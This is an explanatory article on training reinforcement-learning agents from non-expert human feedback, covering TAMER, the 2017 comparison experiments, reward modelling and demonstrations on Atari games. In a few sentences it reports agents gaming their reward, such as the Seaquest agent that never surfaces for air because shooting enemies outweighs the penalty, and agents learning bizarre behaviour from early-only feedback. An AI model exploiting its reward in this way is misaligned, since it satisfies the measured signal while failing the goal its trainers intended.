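# Non-expert human feedback in deep reinforcement learning: when imperfect judges still improve an agent

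## What is non-expert feedback, and how does it train an agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns a task by trial and error. The program receives a number after each action, and training makes the behaviour that earned high numbers more common. Usually an engineer writes the rule that produces the number. Learning from non-expert feedback replaces that rule with judgments from people who don't need to know how to do the task, write code or explain what makes a performance good. In the most common version, they watch short recordings of the program, two at a time, and pick the better one. The wider family of methods is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Most people have encountered it through chatbots, whose makers use it to tune the answers, but researchers developed much of the method on simulated robots and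 video games.

### A robot that learns to walk

A simulated robot with three limbs that meet at one joint might be trained to walk to the right. The agent is the system in training, here the program that controls the robot. Many times a second, it receives an observation, such as the angles of the joints and the speed of each limb, and returns an action, which sets how hard each joint turns. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers.

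The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. The training algorithm changes the policy to increase the total reward over a whole attempt. An engineer might set the reward equal to the distance the robot has just moved to the right. An untrained policy makes the robot twitch and topple. Occasionally a twitch moves it slightly to the right, the reward goes up, and the algorithm makes the actions that led there slightly more likely. After a very large number of these updates, the robot walks.

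Distance is easy to measure but doesn't fully capture good walking, since a robot that throws itself forward and lands on its face also covers ground. Other goals are hard to express as a formula at all. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post by the AI company OpenAI about a system it built with the laboratory DeepMind, describes a robot's backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) attributes part of the difficulty to users, who often understand the goal only implicitly. Such a user recognises good walking on sight without being able to write down the rule.

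### Three meanings of "non-expert"

Writers use "non-expert" for someone who lacks skill at the task, can't reliably judge the results, or doesn't know how the learning system works. A claim that holds for one sense of the term can fail for another.

A football fan who passes poorly can still tell a good pass from a bad one. A retired professional can pass well but may misjudge a pass when tired, hurried or watching from a poor angle. The engineer who built the learning system may know nothing about football. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) use the example of a sports coach, who typically cannot perform at the athlete's level but still gives feedback that helps the athlete. They also suggest that a trainer's skill at the task need not limit what the agent achieves, though their skill at giving feedback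 could well affect it.

Almost everyone lacks skill at the walking robot's task, because nobody has a body of that shape or is used to moving by setting the force at each hinge. Judging the robot's movement is much easier. For most of the robot tasks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the paper behind the OpenAI post, Christiano, Leike and colleagues used contractors who knew neither the simulated robots nor the algorithm, but gave them written instructions to help them judge. For the walker, the contractors were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved to the right, and to break near-ties by how high the centre was. For video games, they were told to play each game for five minutes before judging anyone else's play.

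DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), refers to people "with no technical experience". This describes their knowledge of the learning system and does not address the other two. A lack of judgment is more serious. OpenAI concedes that the algorithm performs only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what correct behaviour looks like.

### What people can tell an agent

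In a demonstration, a person performs the task for the agent to copy, for instance by steering a robot with a joystick. Training a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions is called imitation learning. In a comparison, a rater watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and says which is better. A score is a number given to a single clip, such as seven out of ten. To give a good/bad signal, the rater presses one button for approval and another for disapproval, often while the agent is acting.

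People can also give feedback by changing the agent's behaviour directly. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) distinguish corrections, in which a person supplies an improved version after the attempt, from interventions, in which the person steps in during it. For example, someone might correct a robot's stumble by providing the step it should have taken, or intervene by taking the controls as it begins to tip. An emergency stop takes less effort, but it gives the agent little information because it doesn't show what the robot should have done.

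People who can't do a task can still give comparisons, scores and good/bad signals, because these require only the ability to judge it, whereas demonstrations, corrections and takeovers require some ability to do it. Comparisons have a practical advantage over scores, because a rater who gives scores must keep a private scale steady over hundreds of clips, while a rater who compares only has to judge one clip against another. However, Kaufmann and colleagues note that each comparison carries little information.

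### The training loop

The method of Christiano and colleagues turns comparisons into training in four steps:

1. The agent acts. The current policy controls the robot through many attempts, and the computer records them.
2. Software selects pairs of clips from the recordings and sends them to a rater. In the robot tasks a clip lasts 1.5 seconds. The rater answers "left is better", "right is better", "tie" or "can't tell".
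3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict reward from the answers collected so far. Its input is what the agent observed and did at one instant, and its output is a single number.
4. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much of this predicted reward as possible. The robot begins to behave differently, which yields new clips, and the loop repeats.

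Early on, the rater might see one robot collapse on the spot and another lurch to the right before collapsing, and choose the second. After enough such answers, the reward model gives rightward movement higher rewards, and the policy shifts towards it. Later, the rater may compare a robot that shuffles with one that strides. These answers teach the reward model distinctions it could not have learned from the first clips, because no robot was walking yet.

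The steps run in parallel, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the rater. Software can pick the pairs of clips at random, or it can fit several reward models and pick the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most, as Christiano and colleagues usually did. A "tie" counts as half a vote for each clip, and "can't tell" answers are left out of the data.

The reward model saves human time. A person could supply every reward by hand, and some earlier researchers did use human signals directly as the reward, but modern agents may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A reward model uses a few hundred or a few thousand answers to estimate rewards for behaviour that no rater saw. In the 2017 experiments, raters judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The rater's answers define what counts as good walking, and the agent learns by trial and error how to produce it, so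 the rater doesn't need to know which joint should turn, or when.

### From answers to a reward

The rater gives no numbers, so the reward model needs a rule that connects numbers with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Let R1 be the predicted reward summed over every instant of clip 1, and R2 the same sum for clip 2. Then

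P(rater prefers clip 1) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose that in clip 1 the robot takes a clean step and the reward model's numbers add up to 2, while in clip 2 it shuffles and they add up to 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, and the probability that the rater prefers clip 1 is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Equal totals give 0.5. A lead of 3 gives about 0.95.

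The result depends only on the difference between the totals. Dividing top and bottom by exp(R1) turns the formula into 1 / (1 + exp(R2 − R1)), so totals of 12 and 11 also give 0.73. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other.

The formula also describes one kind of imperfect rater, who senses each clip's value with some random noise and picks the clip that seems better. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, the rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Such a rater often picks the wrong clip when the two are close in value, but seldom does when one is far better. Christiano and colleagues also allow for some answers being entirely random.

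Fitting the reward model means adjusting its network until it assigns high probability to the rater's answers. The error is measured by the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum, over all comparisons, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's answer. If the rater chooses clip 1 in the example, the loss is −ln(0.73), about 0.31. If the rater chooses clip 2, to which the model gave a probability of 0.27, the loss is about 1.31. A confident wrong prediction adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one. Training raises the predicted reward of the clip the rater chose and lowers that of the other, most strongly when the model gave the rater's choice a low probability.

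A person's answer indicates which clip they preferred, but not which moment made them prefer it. The reason may have been a clean step that lasted a third of a second in an otherwise unremarkable clip. The network can identify that step only by fitting many comparisons at once. People tend to prefer clips with clean steps over clips without them, whatever else the clips show, so assigning more reward to those steps lowers the loss.

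### Why the zero point and the scale are arbitrary

Comparisons between clips cannot determine the zero point of the learned reward. If 10 were added to the reward at every instant, the totals for two 30-instant clips would both rise by 300, so the difference between them and the predicted choice would stay the same. Christiano and colleagues therefore shift the predicted rewards so that their average is zero.

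This is harmless when all of a robot's attempts last equally long, because the constant adds the same amount to every policy's total. But it can do harm when the length varies. Suppose an attempt ends as soon as the robot falls. If every instant upright earns slightly more than zero, the best policy is to stay up. If subtracting a constant makes every instant earn less than zero, the best policy is to fall at once. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that in tasks of variable length, two reward functions that differ by a constant can predict exactly the same choices yet have different best policies. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all attempts a fixed length, though they did so for a different reason. When an attempt ends with a fall, the ending gives the agent information about the task that no rater supplied.

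The rater's choices don't determine the scale of the learned reward, even though doubling every reward changes the formula's output. In the example, the gap of 1 becomes 2, and the probability of picking clip 1 rises from 0.73 to 0.88. But a rater who picks clip 1 88% of the time may see a large difference between the clips, or may see a small one and judge it very consistently. Researchers express that consistency as a multiplier on the gap, which the plain formula sets to 1 by convention. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that the multiplier can't be worked out from choices alone; one would need to test the rater on a task whose reward is already known. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned reward to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the video games, to suit the settings of their training algorithms.

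Doubling all rewards doesn't change how policies rank by total reward, so the best way to walk is still the best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for when such differences between reward functions matter. Several reward functions may fit even unlimited data equally well, but this is no problem for training a policy if they all lead to policies that are best under the reward the rater had in mind.

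### Simulated raters

Many experiments in this field replace the human rater with a simulated one, a program that compares clips using the true reward. The true reward is the score that defines success in the experiment, and the agent never sees it. For the walker, the program adds up the true reward in each clip and immediately picks the clip with the higher total. Christiano and colleagues trained some agents with such a program and others with human raters, then measured both sets of agents against the true reward.

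Simulated raters are cheap and fast, don't tire, and let researchers repeat an experiment many times with one thing changed. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the practical difficulties of collecting human answers, from interface design to unreliable responses, may explain why so many studies use simulated raters. But a program that always picks the higher sum is a poor model of a person. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of standard tests on simulated walking and object-handling tasks, therefore includes simulated raters with various built-in irrationalities and measures how well a learning method withstands them. A good result shows that the method tolerates the errors programmed into these raters, but human raters may make others.

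## What did the first deep-learning experiments with non-expert raters find?

The first deep-learning experiments grew out of older work in which people gave approval signals instead of comparisons. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced a method called TAMER. The rater watches the agent and presses one key to approve of what it has just done or another to disapprove. The agent uses these signals to fit a model that predicts how strongly the rater would approve of each possible action in a given situation, and it takes the action with the highest prediction. If the rater keeps disapproving of an action, its prediction drops below that of another action, and the agent tries the other one. The model doesn't change when the rater presses neither key, because the rater may have looked away or may already be satisfied.

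### Training by approval

In Tetris, the player fits falling pieces together to clear rows, and a badly placed piece may not end the game until much later. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has to work out which of many earlier moves caused the loss. A person sees the gap a bad piece leaves as soon as it lands and disapproves at once. Knox and Stone reasoned that such a rater has already considered the move's long-term effects, so a TAMER agent seeks immediate approval and doesn't add up future reward.

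Nine people trained Tetris agents by signalling approval, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. They learned quickly, but their performance peaked far below that of some automatic methods, which eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

Nineteen people trained agents on a second task, Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so the software spread each feedback signal over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. The four raters without a computer-science background did as well as the other fifteen, or marginally better, though four people is a small sample and the task was simple. Skill at giving feedback did matter. Agents trained by the best five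 raters consistently beat the two automatic learners, while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than the better automatic learner.

Knox and Stone also helped the raters prepare. They gave people from outside computer science two practice periods in Tetris, with advice on strategy in between, such as rewarding a rare good move heavily. They told the AI students and postdocs who trained Mountain Car agents to drive the car themselves first, until they had a clear idea of the fastest route.

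TAMER's model was a weighted sum of features that its designers had chosen, which is too simple for an agent that sees only a screen. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced it with a deep neural network and tested the agent on the Atari game Bowling. The agent received the two latest screen images and could move up, move down, bowl or do nothing. Before anyone gave feedback, the researchers trained the image-processing part of the network to compress and reconstruct screens from random play, so the network had less to learn from human feedback. They also stored every feedback signal and reused it many times.

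Nine people took part. Each played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained a fresh agent for 15 minutes, typically giving about 1,000 feedback signals. On average, the agents passed their raters' scores after seven minutes, and by the end they had passed the score of a professional games tester. Six of the nine agents outplayed the person who had trained them. The original TAMER and two standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes. Several recent algorithms had scored 35 to 70 out of a possible 270 even after days of training.

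Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, take this as confirmation that a rater's skill at the task doesn't limit the agent's. The result is good evidence for that claim in Bowling, where each throw has a visible outcome within seconds. Raters tended to wait for the pins to fall, usually two to four seconds after the action that mattered, and the software credited their signals to the agent's actions from the previous four seconds. When Warnell and colleagues tried a formula that gave most of the credit to more recent actions, the agents did worse.

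A simulated robot has no such convenient moment to judge, because it adjusts several joints many times a second. Zhang and colleagues also note that people find it hard to say whether a single action is good when the body is unlike their own. Christiano and colleagues asked people to judge whole clips instead. Warnell and colleagues point out that this method takes more computing, since it needs a simulator running in the background for around 10 million steps, while Deep TAMER ran on an ordinary laptop.

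### The 2017 comparison experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on 15 standard tasks. Eight used simulated robots: a pendulum, a double pendulum, an arm that must touch a target (Reacher), and five bodies that must travel (Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant). The other seven were Atari games. Human raters made 700 comparisons for each robot and 5,500 for each game.

The clips lasted one to two seconds, and raters took three to five seconds on average to answer. At that pace, 700 answers take 35 to 58 minutes. Across the experiments, the human time per task ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

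The experiments used agents trained by error-free simulated raters to measure how much human error hurt performance. They also used agents trained on the true reward by ordinary reinforcement learning to measure how much performance was lost by learning only from comparisons.

To make the test fair, Christiano and colleagues had to ensure that the agent could learn the goal only from human feedback, so they blacked out the score on the Atari screens and the speedometer in the driving game Enduro. In the robot tasks, they dropped the standard penalty for large joint forces, because a person watching a clip can't see those forces. This was reasonable, but it means that the raters never had to judge anything that the clips did not show.

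The Atari agents trained for 50 million steps each. A pair of clips covers 50 steps, so 5,500 pairs cover at most 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of the agent's experience. This agrees with the "less than 1%" in Christiano and colleagues' full paper, but the abstract on the conference website and DeepMind's announcement both give a figure of about 0.1%.

Christiano and colleagues also estimated the cost of training an agent on one game. A day on a rented machine cost about $25, and collecting 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already similar, they argued that further savings in human time would bring diminishing returns. The estimate depends on cheap labour, since five hours from a specialist at $100 an hour would cost $500, twenty times as much as the computing.

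### Results on the robots

With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robot tasks, although their progress was less steady. Human answers were usually only slightly less useful than simulated ones. Depending on the task, the same result required between one and about two times as many human answers as simulated ones.

On Ant, a robot with several legs, human raters did significantly better than simulated ones. The simulated rater used the true reward, while human raters followed the researchers' instructions to prefer the robot that was standing upright and to consider speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. Staying upright was a useful first step towards walking, and the true reward's own bonus for it was less effective. Human raters therefore did better because their instructions described a better way to reach the goal, and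 a simulated rater with the same instructions might have done equally well.

Christiano and colleagues also found that 1,400 simulated comparisons produced slightly better agents than the true reward. They suggested that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning it gave the agent credit earlier. If a crouch usually comes before a long hop, a reward model may learn to reward the crouch too, so the agent receives some reward before it can hop.

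One reviewer for NIPS (2017), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, was not convinced by this explanation. In a review published with the paper, the reviewer objected that simulated comparisons are derived from the true reward and so should do strictly worse than the reward itself. Comparisons can't reveal anything about the goal that the true reward leaves out, but an agent with limited practice may still learn faster from a less exact signal if it arrives earlier. The experiments did not separate this effect from other possible causes, and the reviewer asked for a more rigorous analysis.

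### Results on the Atari games

The games were harder. The table below sets out the guidance that contractors received for each game and how the agents did.

| Game | What contractors were to look for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Shoot enemy ships and avoid being shot | Simulated comparisons matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Pong | Get the ball past the opponent and keep it out of your own side | Simulated comparisons matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning |
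| Seaquest | Shoot fish and submarines, collect divers, keep enough air, avoid hits | Simulated comparisons came close in the end, but more slowly |
| Qbert | Change the colour of blocks without falling off or meeting enemies | Simulated comparisons came close in the end; with human raters, the agent never cleared the first level |
| SpaceInvaders | Shoot enemy ships and avoid being shot | Simulated comparisons never matched ordinary reinforcement learning, but agents often passed the first level |
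| Breakout | Hit the ball, break blocks, don't lose the ball | Simulated comparisons never matched ordinary reinforcement learning; agents scored 20, or 50 with enough comparisons |
| Enduro | Pass cars and don't let them pass you | Human raters did better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

On most games, agents trained by people did about as well as those trained by simulated raters with the same number of comparisons, or slightly worse. Often 5,500 human answers trained an agent about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues name three possible reasons for the difference: contractors made mistakes, different contractors who worked on the same agent disagreed, and they answered at an uneven rate. When answers come in a burst, they all concern the agent's behaviour at one stage of training. If contractors then take a break, the agent moves on to situations that nobody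 has judged. On Hopper, a single contractor who departed from the usual schedule made the agent's progress irregular.

Qbert was the clearest failure. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks, changing their colour and avoiding enemies. Christiano and colleagues suspected that clips of under two seconds were too confusing for people to judge. This didn't affect the simulated rater, which just added up the points.

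Enduro shows the opposite case. The player scores by overtaking other cars, but an untrained agent pressing buttons at random almost never does so, and so seldom receives any reward to learn from. A rater who follows the score therefore has little basis for preferring one clip to another. Human raters tended to favour the clip in which the car came closer to passing, even if it failed. This rewarded the agent for gradual progress, and it outperformed A3C, the algorithm that the researchers used for ordinary training on the games. Another standard algorithm, DQN, could already learn from the score to play Enduro about as well as the agent trained by people, so the result shows an advantage over A3C but not over learning from the score in general.

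In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues describe the game results in stronger terms than the full paper does. They call the Enduro result superhuman and state that the method "failed to work at all" on games like Qbert and Breakout. In the full paper, however, simulated raters did produce an agent that could play Breakout, though not very well. According to Zhang and colleagues, Ibarz and colleagues later extended the method by adding demonstrations.

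### Backflips and other new behaviours

A task with a known reward doesn't need human raters. Christiano and colleagues therefore also trained three behaviours for which no reward existed:

- Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do backflips and land upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.
- Cheetah, a two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg, from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour.
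- The Enduro car learned to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them, from about 1,300 comparisons. It managed this for much of the game but became confused when the background changed.

The backflip is the study's best-known result. The rater worked for less than an hour while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI also spent two hours writing a reward for the same trick by hand. The formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that rose with the robot's height and included two smaller terms. It worked, but OpenAI considered the resulting flip much less elegant than the one trained from feedback. OpenAI had built one of the two methods, judged the flips from video, and had no true reward to check that judgment against. Still, the example shows how quickly a person can convey a goal that is awkward to write down.

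### How non-expert were the raters?

Leike and colleagues wrote that as little as 30 minutes of feedback from "a non-expert" could teach the system new behaviours such as backflips. But the full paper says the researchers gave the feedback for all three new behaviours themselves. Like everyone else, they lacked skill at the task, but they certainly knew how the learning system worked. A researcher who knows how the reward model learns may favour a half-turn early in training because it leads towards a full flip, while a contractor might see two failed flips and rate them equally.

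An author also judged Reacher and Cheetah because time was short. Contractors judged the other six robot tasks and the seven games. These 13 tasks are the study's evidence on non-expert raters, though even in these the researchers supplied much of the judgment.

Their written guide included rules for weighing events within a clip, as well as the goal. For Reacher, an arm that stays at a medium distance from the target is better than one that is near for a while and then far away. For the double pendulum, a steady medium height is better than a mixture of high and low. In the games, a clip that begins after the player has died counts as average play, but a clip that shows the death is definitely bad.

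Contractors were also told to judge only what they saw and to ignore how the agent had reached its situation, including how many lives it had left or which level it was on. This made their answers fit the reward model better, because the model counts only what happens in the clip. Without this instruction, a person might prefer the clip in which the agent is further ahead in the game, even if it does nothing useful there, and the reward model would then assign reward to the wrong actions.

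The five minutes of play before judging a game had a similar purpose. Christiano and colleagues warned contractors that someone who has never played a game often can't tell from short clips what it is about. Five minutes is long enough to learn that the submarine in Seaquest runs out of air, though not to become good at the game.

One NIPS reviewer called the raters "human experts". The contractors were not experts in robots or algorithms, but the term is less inaccurate for their ability to judge. They had clear criteria for tasks whose important events were visible on the screen. The study had no group without the guide, so it can't show how much the guide helped. It also didn't have contractors and authors judge the same task, which would have measured how much knowing the system helped.

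The results for individual tasks also rest on little data. Each result for human raters comes from a single run, while those for simulated raters are averages of five runs on the robots and three on the games. Reinforcement learning results can vary by chance between runs on the same task, so the difference between "half as efficient" on one robot and "equally efficient" on another may partly reflect luck. The overall pattern is more reliable, because human raters produced useful learning on most of the 15 tasks.

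### What should raters be asked?

Christiano and colleagues also changed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. They used simulated raters for these tests, with 700 comparisons for each robot and usually 5,500 for each game. Because the raters were simulated, the results show which kinds of answer a reward model learns from most easily, but not which kinds people find easiest to give.

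The first change replaced comparisons with numerical scores. The simulated rater reported the exact total reward in each clip, and the reward model learned to predict it. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though a perfect score contains more information than a perfect comparison. This is probably because rewards vary greatly in size. Suppose that some clips are worth about 200 points and others about 3. The reward model's error is the square of the difference between its prediction and the score, so being wrong by 10 on a 200-point clip gives an error of 100, while mistaking a 2-point clip for a 4-point clip gives an error of only 4. Training then focuses on the high-scoring clips and neglects differences that an agent needs to learn early on. Comparing the 2-point and 4-point clips trains the model on that difference directly.

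In the games, the researchers had already reduced each reward to little more than its sign, so its size no longer caused trouble. Scores and comparisons gave clearly different results on individual games, but neither was better overall. The case for comparisons in games therefore depends on whether raters find them easier to give consistently. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons of clips than consistent scores, especially for the robots and the new behaviours, but they report this as their experience and give no measurements.

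They next replaced the clips with single frames, in the robot tasks only. Performance fell sharply, and they concluded that matching the original results would take significantly more comparisons. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame.

The best clip length depends on how long people take to answer. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on, so a slightly longer clip added almost no time. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers tried to choose the shortest length in that range, which was one to two seconds. In the games, longer clips were often easier to judge as well, since a single frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

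The timing of the questions mattered too: agents whose raters answered only at the start of training sometimes learned bizarre behaviour.

Finally, Christiano and colleagues tested their usual way of choosing clips, by disagreement between reward models. Three models predicted the answers for ten times as many pairs as the rater would see, and the rater was shown the pairs with the most disagreement, since there is little point in asking a question when the models already agree on the answer. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Disagreement is only a rough guide to how useful an answer will be. For example, the models may disagree about a strange tumble that the robot will never repeat, and settling the matter doesn't help it walk. Christiano and colleagues would have preferred to choose the questions whose answers were expected to improve the agent most, but this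 is far harder to calculate, and they left it for later work.

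## How do comparisons differ from demonstrations?

A person giving a demonstration has to perform the task, while a person giving a comparison only has to recognise the better of two attempts. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, note that some people who do a task well still struggle to guide a robot through it by remote control or by moving its arm. Others lack the precision, timing or physical ability to do the task at all. Any of these people might still judge the result well.

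A demonstration gives the agent an action for every situation it covers, whereas with comparisons the agent has to find the actions itself. A demonstration can also show the agent parts of the task that it would never reach alone, but it doesn't show which actions were mistakes or whether a better method exists.

A comparison also records which clip the rater prefers, but not by how much. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that a rater will prefer the better clip to a 10-point clip whether it is worth 11 points or 100. The reward model can learn how far apart the clips' values are only if other comparisons happen to link them.

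### Why copying stays near the demonstrator's level

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, pairs each observation in a recording with the action the demonstrator took, and adjusts the policy until it gives those actions high probability. This procedure does not measure whether an action was good, so if a player steers too late on every bend, the most accurate copy will too.

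According to Brown, Goo and Niekum, a cloned policy usually performs about as well as the demonstrator does on average. It may do slightly better if the demonstrator's mistakes are spread roughly evenly at random. For example, if a player presses the correct button nine times out of ten at a certain bend and a random one otherwise, a policy that always takes the most common action will press the correct button every time. The policy will still copy habitual mistakes, because in those cases the most common action is the wrong one.

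Inverse reinforcement learning can still reproduce a demonstrator's mistakes. It infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations, then trains an agent on that reward. Most versions look for a reward that makes the demonstrator's behaviour appear close to the best possible. If the player steers late, the inferred reward favours late steering, and the agent learns to do the same.

### Why copying errors compound

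A cloned policy learns only from situations that the demonstrator visited. If a walking robot leans slightly further than the demonstrator ever did, the recordings contain no example of how to recover. The policy has to extrapolate, and a bad action makes the robot lean further, into a situation that resembles the recordings even less.

Suppose the copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping at each step and never recovers from a slip. Over an attempt of 1,000 steps, it loses about 48 steps on average. Over 2,000 steps it loses about 187, almost four times as many, because a longer attempt has more chances to slip and more steps to lose after a slip. In the classical theory of imitation learning, a copy's shortfall therefore grows with the square of the task's length.

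That theory has since changed. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer result by Foster and colleagues that the number of demonstrations required need not grow with the length of the task if the loss function is suitable, the demonstrator never errs, and the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. Sriraman and colleagues then consider a demonstrator who sometimes errs and a learner that is supposed to match the demonstrator's error-free play. The number of demonstrations required can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. A demonstrator who errs on 10% of steps completes 100 steps without a mistake about once in 38,000 attempts, so the demonstrations almost never include a clean performance.

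The requirement grows much more slowly if the learner acts for itself and the demonstrator says what they would do in each situation the learner reaches, so that the learner gets advice about its own mistakes. Sriraman and colleagues found the same advantage in experiments where a language model learned addition and school mathematics from an imperfect teacher. However, the teacher must still know the right action, and a person who can't do the task doesn't know it.

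### How a learned reward can pass the demonstrator's level

An agent that trains on a learned reward practises the task, so it experiences the consequences of its own mistakes and can discover actions that no person has shown it. The reward model only has to rank the new behaviour correctly when it appears.

Brown and colleagues give a condition under which an agent is certain to do better than the demonstrator. Let J* be the total true reward of the best possible policy and J_D the average total of the demonstrations. The agent's total exceeds J_D if

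J* − J_D > e_policy + 2 × e_reward / (1 − γ)

Here e_reward is the largest error in the learned reward at any instant, and e_policy measures how far the trained agent's behaviour differs from that of the best policy. The discount factor γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 and a reward error of at most 0.01, the last term equals 2. Suppose the best possible total is 100 and training is perfect, so e_policy is zero. If the demonstrator averages 90, the gap of 10 is larger than 2, so the agent is guaranteed to do better. If the demonstrator averages 99, the gap is only 1, so the agent may still do better but is not guaranteed to.

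Poor demonstrators are therefore easier to beat if the learned reward is accurate. That condition is hard to meet because e_reward covers every situation, including those no person has judged.

### Nine Atari games with both kinds of feedback

Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparisons on nine Atari games. A professional games tester recorded three to nine games of each, and the agent first learned to copy these recordings. A rater then compared 500 pairs of clips from the agent's play, each clip lasting about 1.7 seconds, and a reward model learned from the answers. From then on, the agent practised on the predicted reward while the rater made more comparisons, bringing the total to 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133, depending on the run.

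Most of these comparisons came from a simulated rater that followed the game's score. In a smaller set of runs, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning made the comparisons. Agents trained on the contractors' comparisons did about as well on most games as those trained on simulated ones, but clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

The table shows the tester's average score and the scores of agents trained with 6,800 simulated comparisons. The agents in the middle column were also trained with comparisons that the software made by pairing early clips of the agent with clips of the tester and marking the tester's as better.

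| Game | Demonstrator's average | Comparisons and demonstrations | Comparisons alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 100 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | More comparisons did not help |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | No progress |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | No progress |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 5,800 |
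| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 1,000 |

In Pong, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and the first to 21 wins. The tester lost by eight points on average and scored 0 in the best recording, so an agent that copied the tester perfectly would lose most games. The trained agent scored 19, equivalent to winning 21–2. Comparisons made this possible because the simulated rater preferred clips in which the agent won points, whether or not the tester had ever played that way.

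In Enduro, the tester averaged 641, with a best game of 803. The agent trained with the tester's demonstrations scored 1,200, but without any demonstrations it scored 1,600. Part of the training rule kept pushing the agent to copy the tester, who was not very good at this game. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed that part of the rule, the agent's score rose.

Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman performance only in these two games. The agent also scored above the tester's average in Breakout, but its results there varied greatly from run to run, depending on whether it discovered it could tunnel behind the wall of blocks. In the other six games, the agent scored far below the tester. In Seaquest, it never learned to bring the submarine up for air. The penalty for losing the game was small, and the agent could more than make up for it by shooting enemies for longer.

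The paper's abstract reports that the method "beats the imitation learning baseline in 7 games". The baseline agent only copied the demonstrations, so this figure reflects the benefit of adding comparisons, not wins over the human. The discussion section ties the figure to small amounts of feedback, about 1,000 comparisons. The results section instead reports that the method did better than copying on every game except Private Eye, and did so in every condition on six of the nine games. The abstract's figure therefore best supports the claim that about 1,000 comparisons are usually enough to improve on copying alone.

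### Why demonstrations help an agent explore

Comparisons help little if the agent never does anything worth preferring. This problem had already appeared with Enduro in the 2017 experiments. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must cross a room full of hazards before earning any points, so the simulated rater marked almost every early pair of clips as equal, and the agent made no progress with comparisons alone.

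Demonstrations solve this problem because the copied policy sometimes reaches the parts of the game where points are available. Some clips then show a success and others don't, so the rater can prefer one to another. With both demonstrations and comparisons, the agent scored 3,000, less than a tenth of the tester's average. But an agent with the same demonstrations and full access to the game's score reached only 4,640, so much of the remaining gap came from how hard the game was for the learning algorithm.

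One fifth of the recorded demonstrations, typically a single game, improved performance significantly, and half worked about as well as all of them. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than an agent with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

The demonstrations were less helpful where the tester played badly. In Breakout, marking the tester's clips as better than the agent's lowered the agent's score. Copying was also sensitive to small visual differences. Ibarz and colleagues once blanked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the recordings than in the agent's view, which reduced the agent's score to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

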